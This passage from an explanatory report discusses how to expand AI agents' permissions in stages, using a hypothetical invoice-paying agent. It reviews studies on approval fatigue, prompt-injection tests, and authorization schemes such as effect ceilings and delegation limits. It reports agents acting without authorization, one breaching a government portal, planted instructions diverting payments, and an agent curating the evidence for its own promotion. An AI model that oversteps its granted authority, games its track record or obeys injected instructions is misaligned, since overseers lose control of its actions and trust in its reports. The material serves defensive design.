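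One of the agencies' scenarios describes a danger that a system of permission stages can miss. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The agent became more dangerous as others began to trust it, although it never moved to a higher stage, so a firm needs to review an agent's stage regularly even when nobody has asked for more authority.

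The NCSC gives similar advice in its own summary, carried by New Business. It recommends starting with tightly bounded pilots and building confidence before expanding them. Before connecting an agent to real systems, the organisation should also decide who approves its access and who can stop it. The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had authorised. Turner reports that this advice tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, they should also keep reassessing whether that autonomy is proportionate to the risk they can tolerate. An agent therefore doesn't have to reach the top stage, and C can stay at the approval stage if it saves enough work there.

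### The cost of going slowly

Caution also carries risks. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warns that attacks using AI will grow while autonomous defence may struggle to keep up, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Defenders, unlike attackers, can't let an agent loose and accept that it may break things, which Chismon blames more on organisational politics than on technical difficulty.

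The NCSC still proposes automating in stages, estimating the risk of each defensive action and starting with the safest, which often means advising a person rather than changing a system. Chismon also wants research into proving that an action is low-risk. For example, AI might help show that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect, which would make it safer to block the others automatically. Better knowledge of the system can thus justify a permission even for a fairly new agent, without waiting for a long record of success.

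Speed matters much less for paying invoices than for stopping an intruder, who can do more damage every minute a defender waits for approval. A supplier can usually wait until the afternoon. The main drawback of requiring approval is the time it takes Dana. At two minutes each, 200 approvals take her nearly seven hours. If the firm keeps C at the approval stage for too long, a colleague may give C a password to get round the queue. The firm would then have less control than if it had openly allowed C to pay small invoices.

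Before planning stages of permission, a firm should ask whether it needs the agent. The Five Eyes agencies advise considering other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping processes that add little value. They recommend agents for repetitive, well-defined, low-risk work, which an ordinary program can often do. Dana's employer could ask its regular suppliers to submit invoices through a form with fixed fields, and a short script could match them against purchase orders and the supplier register. Instructions hidden in an invoice wouldn't change what the script does, and the firm could keep the agents for unusual invoices that the script can't handle.

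## What evidence and monitoring can justify more permission

Suppose agent C has sent 300 payments with Dana's approval, and nobody has found anything wrong with them. Her manager proposes moving C up the ladder so that it can pay invoices under $500 without asking. "It has behaved well, so it may do more" is how people often decide about a new clerk. For C, the argument rests on four premises:

- Future payments will resemble the past 300.
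- Somebody would have noticed a bad payment.
- C is still the same agent.
- Nobody attacked C during the trial, and nobody will.

### Three hundred clean payments

Even if all four premises hold, 300 good payments in a row only put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on C's failure rate. If each payment independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of 300 good ones in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% at p = 1%. C's failure rate may be much lower, but its record is also compatible with up to about 100 bad payments in the next 10,000.

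As a rule of thumb, the bound after n clean payments is 3/n. C would need about 3,000 clean payments to lower the bound to one in 1,000, or seven months at 20 payments per working day. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take six years at the same rate.

The payments also have to be independent tests. If the 300 invoices came from 12 suppliers, and C's mistakes depend mostly on the invoice's layout, C has passed closer to 12 tests than 300. The bound for 12 tests is 22%.

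Promoting C weakens the first premise, because the purpose is to let C do something new. The 300 payments were also the joint work of C and Dana. If Dana corrected nine drafts before C sent them, the bank's records show no errors even though C made nine. The firm should count those corrections as failures when it decides whether C can work without her.

### How people supervise agents

The second premise depends on how well people watch for bad payments. If Dana catches only a fraction d of them, the 1% bound becomes 1%/d, which is 2% if she catches half.

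In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with models that customers reach through its public interface. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

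Anthropic infers that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The interruptions therefore show that users were engaged, but not that they would have caught a harmful action.

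Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, so the figures aren't evidence that less supervision improves the work.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual tool calls from customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. A Claude model classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper bounds. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the result, whereas a payment to the wrong supplier may not produce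 any error message.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

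A better test used 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

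If Dana caught bad payments at the testers' rate, her 300 clean approvals would be compatible with about 730 bad payments in 10,000. She is probably more careful than they were, because the testers weren't working on their own projects. But she may well be less careful with her two-hundredth approval of the day than with her tenth.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it leaves out unflagged sessions and users chose the mode themselves.

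People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

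Another group wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, they had personally approved 133. For a third group, a model first decided which actions needed approval. It referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of them.

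Yan's study used a script, and some participants in the rule-writing group joined later without random assignment. The unwanted actions were also generally milder than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so the two catch rates aren't directly comparable. Still, Yan's participants saw few prompts, each with a plain description of the action, which may have helped them catch the unwanted ones.

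Unclear approval prompts cause trouble. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with how agents used files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

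A firm that extends permission in stages risks mistaking fatigue for trust. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. If a system promotes C because Dana has approved 200 payments in a row, she may have approved them because she was too tired to check.

A firm can check whether supervision is getting weaker. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates change with fatigue, auditing past decisions and rotating people between tasks. It also recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval be responsible for giving it. Dana's employer could also measure d by occasionally putting a known bad invoice in her queue, with the transfer disabled.

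### Changes and attacks

The third premise fails whenever the firm changes C. If it replaced C's model after payment 200, only the last 100 payments are evidence about the current agent, and the bound rises to 3%. New tools, instructions or memories can matter as much as a new model, which is one reason to let a permission lapse when the agent changes.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The 1% bound applies to honest mistakes on ordinary invoices, but an attacker chooses the invoice. If nobody attacked C during the trial, the firm has not tested its resistance to attack, and the upper bound on an attack's success rate is still 100%. A clean record at a $500 limit is also weak evidence of what will happen at $2,000, because the higher limit makes C a more attractive target.

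Tests with planted instructions can narrow the uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. Because the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack, counting only the 72 scenarios gives a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the success rate. The bound would be about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent.

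Neither bound applies to an attacker who adapts to the system. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't redesign them for the three it tested. A thief who can keep trying can also succeed with a low success rate. If each doctored invoice independently has a 1% chance of fooling C, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred will work.

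### The reliability of a chain

C's record isn't enough to judge a payment that also depends on A and B. If each of the three agents independently succeeds 99% of the time, all three succeed about 97% of the time (0.99³ ≈ 0.970). Ten such agents all succeed about 90% of the time.

Errors aren't independent when agents share a model or read the same misleading document. If ten agents each process 99% of invoices correctly, the chain succeeds on 99% of invoices when they all fail on the same ones, and on 90% when no two fail on the same one. So when every step has to go right, correlated errors can make the chain more reliable than the product of the agents' success rates.

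Shared mistakes do much more harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's errors. If two readers are each wrong on 1% of invoices, and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on one invoice in 10,000. If they always fail on the same invoices, both are wrong on one in 100, so adding the second reader achieves nothing, where independence would have brought a hundredfold improvement. Kim and colleagues found in their comparison that models from different companies also share many mistakes.

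Anthropic's experiment suggests that people and models can miss the same dangers too. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Correlated errors also tend to happen at the same time. If a large supplier changes its invoice template, every copy of C could make the same mistake that afternoon. The firm could lose a great deal of money in one day, even if the yearly average still looked acceptable.

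The firm can avoid relying on multiplication by testing the chain as a whole. If 300 invoices go through A, B and C correctly, the bound of 1% applies to the whole chain, however the agents' errors are related. The invoices still have to be independent and representative of future ones, and the result doesn't cover attacks unless some of the test invoices contain them.

### What faster detection buys

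Monitoring can limit losses even when nobody knows how likely C is to fail. Suppose an attacker takes over C and makes 40 payments of $500 every hour. The firm loses $20,000 an hour, so it loses $120,000 if it stops C after six hours but only $5,000 if it stops C after fifteen minutes.

Losses can continue after the alarm sounds, until the payments stop. If the bank accepts C's token for ten minutes after the firm revokes it, the $5,000 loss grows to about $8,300. A firm should therefore run a drill to measure the whole delay, from the first bad payment to the last.

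Detection can take much longer than six hours. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days later, and notified the agency on 10 September. Anyone reviewing the agent's record in July would not have known to count the breach against it.

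To catch a problem within fifteen minutes, C's employer would need automatic checks, such as an alert when hourly spending is unusually high or a payment has no purchase order. If a check wrongly flags 1% of good payments, then at 40 payments an hour it will raise about three false alarms in an eight-hour day. That number is manageable, but if only one payment in 10,000 is bad, there will be roughly a hundred false alarms for every real one, and whoever reads them will get tired too. Having the software pause C before asking a person would be safer.

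Faster detection helps most when harm builds up over time. It helps much less when an agent emails the customer database to a stranger, because the first email does most of the harm.

### Conditions for promotion

A firm should therefore check three things before it lets C pay unattended:

- Coverage: the record includes enough of every kind of case the new stage will allow, including attacks, and the firm knows how many failures its reviewers would have missed.
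- Time to detection: the firm can detect and stop a problem before it has lost more than it can bear.
- Ability to undo: the firm can cancel or recover a bad payment after it has detected it.

Being able to undo actions can partly make up for slow detection. If the firm holds every payment for a day and reliably notices a takeover within six hours, it can cancel all 240 bad payments and reduce the loss from $120,000 to nothing. Fast detection and a reliable way to undo actions can also justify promoting C on a fairly short record, because a mistaken promotion would do limited harm.

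After a payment agent has made 30,000 payments without a problem, the firm using it knows that the agent rarely makes honest mistakes, but not how it would respond to an attack nobody has tried. A person should therefore continue to approve any action that takes effect at once and can't be reversed, even when the agent has a long record.

### TRAP

A formula could also adjust C's permissions automatically as conditions change. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, examine one called the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP. At regular intervals, it calculates a score

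g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R,

where T is trust in the agent, S is how stable its operation is and R is the risk of its current situation. Each ranges from 0 to 1. Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scores into six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5. For example, trust of 0.68, stability of 0.76 and risk of 0.16 give a score of 0.536, which corresponds to level 3.

TRAP makes authority harder to gain than to lose. To rise one level, an agent must score at least 0.05 above the next level's cut-off for three intervals in a row. If its score falls by more than 0.10 in a single interval, it drops immediately to the level that matches the new score, unless it is already at a lower level. Otherwise its level stays the same. An agent at level 3 therefore needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.70 to reach level 4, but a fall from 0.70 to 0.30 in one interval would take it straight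 from level 4 to level 1.

Shihab and colleagues tested TRAP on 100 simulated histories in which conditions got worse and then recovered. When the decline was sudden, TRAP reduced authority at once. A symmetric rule, which required three observations in either direction, took two intervals longer. TRAP began restoring authority about 11 intervals after the recovery started, compared with 17 for the symmetric rule.

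TRAP did badly when the same decline was gradual. It kept authority above the level the score supported for about 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals before recovery, compared with about 10 for the symmetric rule. If a score falls by 0.08 per interval from 0.70 to 0.30, no single drop exceeds 0.10, so the agent stays at level 4. An attacker who gradually corrupted C's memory might cause this kind of decline. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, but they haven't tested it.

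The weights and cut-offs are design choices that nobody has calibrated against real agents. With these weights the highest possible score is 0.80, but promotion to level 5 requires 0.85, so no agent can reach that level. A fully trusted and stable agent in the riskiest possible situation scores 0.60, which still gives it level 3. To calibrate the score, researchers would need data on how often agents with different scores cause harm. The simulations used no real agent, and the levels didn't correspond to particular permissions.

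TRAP also takes the trust value as given. If the firm bases that value on Dana's approvals, any mistakes in those approvals will carry over into the formula's result.

### Evidence that no longer applies

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a framework called ACCA that keeps track of the evidence behind each permission instead of reducing it to a score. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

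Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ),

where Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings. Suppose C's 300 payments all went to domestic suppliers. When the firm takes on its first foreign supplier, the record is still valid but doesn't apply to foreign payments. Under suitable rules, C could continue paying domestic suppliers alone while Dana approved the foreign payments. TRAP could only raise or lower C's overall level.

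The evidence supporting an agent's permissions can stop applying even if the agent hasn't changed. In Shajari's example, a firm has evaluated a trading agent under certain assumptions about the market. When a severe disruption makes those assumptions false, the agent may lose permission to trade without approval. It can regain that permission when suitable evidence is available, but only within the limit its principal set.

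ACCA also handles approvals that go out of date while an action waits. Each change in the agent's authority advances a counter called the authority epoch. Suppose the system approves an order in epoch 41, and the agent's trading limit then shrinks, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the enforcement point, its epoch no longer matches the current one, so it needs fresh approval.

Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and it rejected outdated orders. These tests show that the software can follow its rules, but not that the rules would prevent bad trades at a real firm.

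People still have to record the conditions under which each piece of evidence was gathered and decide how much authority it justifies. If nobody recorded that C's 300 payments were all domestic, ACCA would have no basis for withdrawing C's permission to pay abroad. ACCA is a good way to check whether past cases still resemble present ones and whether the agent has changed, but it doesn't make up for failures that nobody noticed.

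### A human in every loop

MeriTalk (2026) reports that two US officials disagreed about how closely people should supervise agents at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. But he said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges.

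There is a good case for Phogat's position. A person may recognise that an action is wrong even if no rule anticipated it, and stop it before it does harm. This matters at an agency that holds sensitive law enforcement information, because nobody can undo a leak. In Yan's study, people asked to approve each action blocked more than half of the unwanted ones.

The case for Rojas's position is that human attention runs out, so extra approvals can do harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions, even though some dangerous ones then never reached the reviewer. The simulation assumes fatigue instead of measuring it, so it shows that more review can reduce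 safety, but not at what point that happens for real people.

An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. In Turan's simulation, a malicious request hidden behind 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval when the system sent most routine actions for review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. Anthropic argues in its study of agent autonomy that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer restrictions, but the evidence on fatigue supports its argument.

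The officials may disagree less in practice than their words suggest. In MeriTalk's account, Phogat doesn't specify whether a person must approve each step or only be able to intervene. Rojas has the better argument for routine work that the firm can monitor and reverse, while Phogat's is stronger for actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo. If C handles 200 invoices a day, Dana might see only the ten with a new supplier, changed bank details or an unusually large amount. She could then phone the supplier before approving a payment, which she can't do for all 200.

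Rojas's approach still needs staff to maintain the monitoring, respond to its alarms and decide when a paused agent can resume. An agency that can't afford people to approve actions may not be able to afford people to answer alarms either. In that case, it should give its agents less permission.

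## Limits that stay fixed while permissions grow

Agent C helps write the record used to decide its own promotion. It chooses which invoices to refer to Dana, so if it refers all the awkward ones, the payments it makes alone will look flawless. It may also write the notes she reads before approving the invoices it refers. Both can make C's record look better than it should, even if C isn't cheating. An attacker who had planted instructions in C's memory could have C pay 3,000 invoices correctly, wait for the promotion, and then divert the money.

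Zhang and Zhang accept that an agent may earn more authority by performing well, provided the system also "fixes a bound that no performance can move".

### The effect ceiling

In their model, a user who grants authority to an agent settles three things at the start:

- The effect ceiling, B, is the set of all effects the grant can ever allow.
- The initial active authority, P₀, is the part of B that the agent may use at first.
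- The transition envelope is a list of the changes that the grant may survive, such as a minor update to the agent's model.

An effect is something that happens outside the agent, such as a payment leaving an account. For C, B might contain payments of up to $2,000 to registered suppliers, while P₀ contains only those under $500. As the work goes on, the surrounding software proposes a new active authority, Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ, and a monitor outside the agent computes

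Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B.

If the software proposes letting C pay anyone up to $5,000, C is allowed to make payments only to registered suppliers, of up to $2,000 each. Every stage of a permission ladder therefore stays within the fixed limit B.

The monitor always accepts a reduction in authority. It accepts an expansion only if the evidence meets a condition written into the grant. A sideways change, such as replacing "$500 to any registered supplier" with "$2,000 to suppliers the firm has paid before", counts as an expansion because the new authority includes payments that the old one didn't. Only a new grant from the user can raise B.

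The envelope deals with whether an old grant is still valid for the agent now using it, a separate problem that Zhang and Zhang call authorisation continuity. If the firm switches C to another company's model and the envelope doesn't list that change, the monitor suspends the grant, even if C is only trying to pay a $20 bill. The $2,000 ceiling can't settle whether the grant is still valid, since a completely different agent could stay under it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise recommends that evaluations measure separately whether a grant remains valid after a change and whether the agent's effects stay contained.

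### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under four assumptions, every protected effect falls within at least one ceiling that a user issued, however much the agent changes. Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor finds in a request for action a, and Eff(S, a) the effects that actually follow when the agent is in state S. For any action the monitor admits,

Eff(Sₜ, aₜ) ⊆ Req(aₜ) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B.

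The first step is the assumption that a request covers everything the action does. The second holds because the monitor admits only requests that fit within the active authority, and the third because Pₜ is an intersection with B. The chain covers every protected effect if all of them have to pass the monitor. The proof doesn't use C's track record, so even completely faked evidence can't give C permissions outside B.

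The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions. The first is that the monitor checks every protected effect. This assumption is false if C can reach the bank without going through the monitor, for example by using its old $50,000 credential or the bank's website.

The second condition, that requests cover their effects, is probably the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a vendor updates C's payment tool so that it also emails a confirmation to the address on the invoice. The monitor approves the request to pay without checking the email, because the request doesn't mention it. Zhang and Zhang use a similar case to show that the theorem fails if the monitor isn't kept up to date with such changes. An agent gains a network tool that the monitor doesn't detect, and a request to run a local test then sends the output to an outside server. The agent can repeat this without limit. A firm can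 put its own software between the agent and its tools, but it often can't see what a cloud service does with a request.

The third assumption is that delegation only narrows authority, so any authority C passes on stays within a ceiling some user issued. In the longer version of the proof, this follows from attenuation at each handoff and a chain of finite length. The fourth assumption is that the agent can't reach the monitor. An agent with administrator rights might violate this assumption without malicious intent, for example by editing the payment rules after someone asks it to find out why a payment keeps failing.

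Even when all four hold, the guarantee is limited in two ways. First, an effect only has to fall within one ceiling, so if the treasurer once gave C a separate $50,000 grant, a $40,000 payment is covered. The longer version does require each action to be valid under a single grant, which stops C from combining two narrow ones. Second, the theorem restricts which effects are possible but not how many times they happen, so twenty payments of $2,000 all lie inside B. The model includes a separate budget that the monitor checks before each action, but a firm that left it out would still satisfy the theorem.

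Zhang and Zhang point out that the theorem doesn't cover information flows either, so C could still read a confidential file under one grant and reveal it under another. The theorem also doesn't show that a permitted payment is the right one.

This is a formal result, and nobody has tested the model on working agents. Zhang and Zhang propose that a first study record how often grants persist after a change, how often the changed agent then goes beyond its original effects, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to authorise the agent again. If the last two rates were high, firms would probably switch the envelope off.

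### Evidence the agent can produce itself

Below the ceiling, the protection from the evidence condition depends on who can produce the evidence. Zhang and Zhang work this out by starting from what the agent may do now and adding any authority whose evidence it could produce at that level. They repeat this from each new level until nothing is left to add. If C can produce all the evidence it needs, it can climb to B, and B is the only guaranteed limit on an attacker who controls C.

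Suppose 300 clean payments automatically raise C's limit from $500 to $2,000 per payment. Against an attacker who is willing to wait, the effective limit is $2,000 from the first day of the trial, rather than $500, because C can earn the increase through its own conduct.

A promotion rule keeps C at a lower limit only if it requires something C can't produce, such as an outside audit, a person's signature or a test C can't run on itself. If the promotion needs a manager's signature, the $500 limit holds until she signs. But her signature is less independent than it looks if she bases it on a summary C wrote, or on 300 approvals that Dana clicked through while tired. A test with doctored invoices that someone else chose would be better.

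Evidence that comes from C is still useful. C's error rate is a reasonable guide to honest mistakes, and starting at $500 makes those mistakes cheaper. But authority tends to increase, because evidence C has earned doesn't expire by itself. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing any permission the agent hasn't used for a while. This reduces what C can do at a given moment but doesn't lower the guaranteed limit, since C can earn the permission back in the same way.

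### When an old grant goes stale

Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make a grant out of date. The table applies them to C.

| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | C saves a rule about how to handle urgent invoices | Reassess C, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Tools | The payment tool gains an email function | Work out again what C can do, then narrow its authority or request a new grant |
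| Sub-agents | C starts to use a currency agent | Give the new agent only what its part of the job needs |
| Task phase | C moves from drafting payments to sending them | Require a separate permission for the new phase |
| Source of instructions | Text from a supplier's PDF becomes a standing note in C's memory | Record where the note came from, and review it before C does anything serious |
| Safeguards | Somebody removes the one-day hold on payments | Stop C until a person with higher authority approves the change |

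The categories overlap, since a note copied from a PDF changes both C's memory and the source of its instructions. A change of phase is the easiest to miss, because C has the same model, tools and memory when it sends a payment as when it drafted that payment. A system that compares lists of tools will not detect the change. Comparing every byte of C's state would be too strict, because C's memory changes with each invoice and the grant would lapse after every payment.

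A system in between has to decide which changes matter. Shajari distinguishes changes that could affect an agent's authority from those that prove to affect it when the system re-examines the evidence, so a new memory entry might prompt a check without interrupting C's work. If an agent has learned something relevant to its authority, having the same name isn't enough for it to keep its permissions.

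Old approvals outlive their purpose in practice. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four production coding agents. After 64 ordinary tasks, saved approvals would have let through 11% to 100% of later actions that otherwise needed a person's consent, depending on the agent. Attackers could exploit those approvals. In a controlled test, no attacks succeeded when each approval applied only to the task it was given for, but users would then have to approve the same action again in every new task.

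### C after a model update

Suppose C is at the stage where it pays invoices under $500 on its own, and its provider releases a new version of its model overnight. If the envelope lists minor updates from the same provider, the grant stays valid. But the firm's 300 clean payments are evidence about the old model, so it makes sense to move C back to paying with Dana's approval until it has a new record. The monitor requires no evidence for this change because it reduces C's permissions. If the envelope doesn't list such updates, C can't pay anything until somebody issues a new grant.

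B stays at $2,000 in either case. The new model may read invoices much better, but that only helps C earn authority within the ceiling.

The monitor first has to detect the update. Providers can change a model without announcing it, and Zhang and Zhang treat this as an open problem. A firm could ask its provider for a model version that won't change, or run the same test invoices every morning and look for differences, but neither method is foolproof.

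Suspension, like demotion, leaves people with a day's invoices to handle. The firm could prepare by giving C separate grants for drafting and sending payments. Only the sending grant would end with any model update, so C would keep drafting payments and Dana would send them herself.

### C with its own sub-agent

Now suppose C takes on a sub-agent, D, to convert foreign invoices into dollars. The grant has to allow C to add an agent like this. Zhang and Zhang would have the grant include templates for acceptable sub-agents, which might allow a currency agent but not a second payments agent. D gets permission to look up exchange rates, but no access to the bank.

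Like the earlier currency agent, D can't pay anyone but still affects how much C sends. If a wrong rate leads C to pay $1,900 on an invoice worth $1,240, the payment is still inside B and every assumption of the theorem holds. Dana should therefore go back to approving foreign invoices until the firm has tested C and D together, and do so again if D's model changes, even if C's hasn't.

### Why trust doesn't pass along a chain

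D still needs this testing, even though Dana trusts C and C chose D. Dana trusts C's work on invoices. To trust D because C chose it, she would also need to trust C's judgement of other agents, a different skill that making correct payments doesn't test. C would also need to judge D by what Dana stands to lose, because an agent that is good enough to estimate travel costs may not be good enough to decide how much money to send.

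Even a fairly good judge can recommend unsound agents if they are common. Suppose C accepts 90% of sound agents and 30% of unsound ones. If 80% of the agents on offer are sound, then about 92% of those C accepts are sound (0.72 out of 0.78). In an open marketplace where only 20% are sound, the figure drops to 43% (0.18 out of 0.42), even though C's acceptance rates for sound and unsound agents haven't changed.

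Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind expect that an agent at the top of a chain often can't watch the agents further down, because it has no contract with them or because the agent in between keeps its suppliers private. Their paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), proposes that the middle agent, C, monitor its own sub-agent, D, and pass up a signed report. The agent above C would use a certificate from an outside body to help assess how well C monitors others, and would count C's report only if somebody had tested C as a supervisor. A signed report can still be mistaken, and it can't be trusted at all if an attacker controls C.

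They also suggest "liability firebreaks", points in a chain at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person for new authority. Accepting liability makes sense between companies if the company responsible for the agent has enough money to pay. It doesn't stop a bad payment, and it is no use within a single firm, where Dana's employer would be claiming against itself. Stopping to ask is useful both between companies and within one.

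### Permission to delegate

A firm can therefore grant C permission to pay suppliers without permission to hand work to other agents, or the reverse. The second permission falls under what Tomašev and colleagues call meta-permissions, the rules on which permissions an agent may grant to others. An agent may be able to do a job without knowing enough to judge who else could do it, and would then have to ask an outside verifier to approve the transfer.

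One proposal would set ordinary permissions according to the risk of the work. For low-stakes, easily reversed work, an agent could hold standing permissions based on membership of an organisation, a safety certificate or a good reputation. In high-stakes areas such as healthcare, it would get access only when needed and only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. If its reputation suddenly fell, the system would cancel its active tokens along the whole delegation chain.

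Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole, and its use of reputation brings back the problem of agents producing the evidence used to judge them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could improve its reputation by accepting only easy jobs. Yet they would let agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention, and cap transactions only for those with a low one. Without a ceiling that applies whatever its reputation, an agent could remove its own limits by choosing easy jobs. The payments protocol AP2, which their paper mentions, could provide such a ceiling. In AP2, a principal can sign a mandate that authorises an agent to spend money, which limits how much a failed task can cost.

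*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) is a working example of a system with a separate permission to delegate. Each grant specifies its holder and purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the destinations to which data may go, and a remaining depth. "Delegate" is one of the operations, so a grant can leave it out. When an agent delegates, the new grant must have a smaller depth, and an agent at depth zero can't delegate. If A starts with a depth of 1, it can pass work to C, but C can't pass it on to D.

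Several other designs also limit delegation depth. Muruaga fixes six ceilings at the start of a session, including delegation depth and the number of irreversible effects, and all six can only fall along the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats a maximum depth as an optional condition on a grant. *AESP* (2026), which describes a payment system for agents, sets a default maximum of five.

A depth limit is easy to enforce and keeps the person within a few steps of the action, but it doesn't limit how many agents take part. If every agent may create ten others, a depth of one allows 10 sub-agents, but a depth of five allows 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110. AESP limits the total cost by taking each sub-agent's spending out of its parent's budget, so that all the descendants together can't spend more than the first agent could. A person also has to sign for each new sub-agent,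 and a parent can't approve its own sub-agent's requests. Signing is practical for a handful of permanent agents, but not if C started a new one for each of 200 invoices, when approving a template would make more sense.

A depth limit also counts only the authority that agents pass on. In the $40,000 fraud, B had no payment authority to pass on. It asked C, which had its own. A depth limit wouldn't have applied, so the firm also needs to control which agents can contact one another. Zhou and Zhang cite a system called SAGA that separates permission to contact an agent from permission for the requests that follow. If B had been able to reply only to A, the thief's order would not have reached C directly. However, a list of permitted contacts goes out of date when an agent on it changes, and it's hard to write one for an open marketplace.

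Limits on what an agent may pass on still apply when another agent takes over the work. In one of Tran-Truong and colleagues' examples, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and an orchestrator gives the formatting to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can change the text and return it to the user but can't send it anywhere else, so a hidden instruction to leak clauses fails. In tests with 45 planted instructions, one open model tried to do what the attacker wanted 42 times and another 44 times, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. In longer conversations, the leak rate fell from 84% to 20%, with all the tasks still completed.

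DelegateGuard doesn't inspect the content of a message or the amount of data in it. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor with this limit can prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see, such as a public comment page. DelegateGuard also can't correct an initial grant that was too broad.

C needs all three kinds of limit, but the limit on what it may pass on gives the most protection. If D can only look up exchange rates, it hardly matters how many other agents D consults, although one of them might supply the wrong rate.

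### Too low or too high

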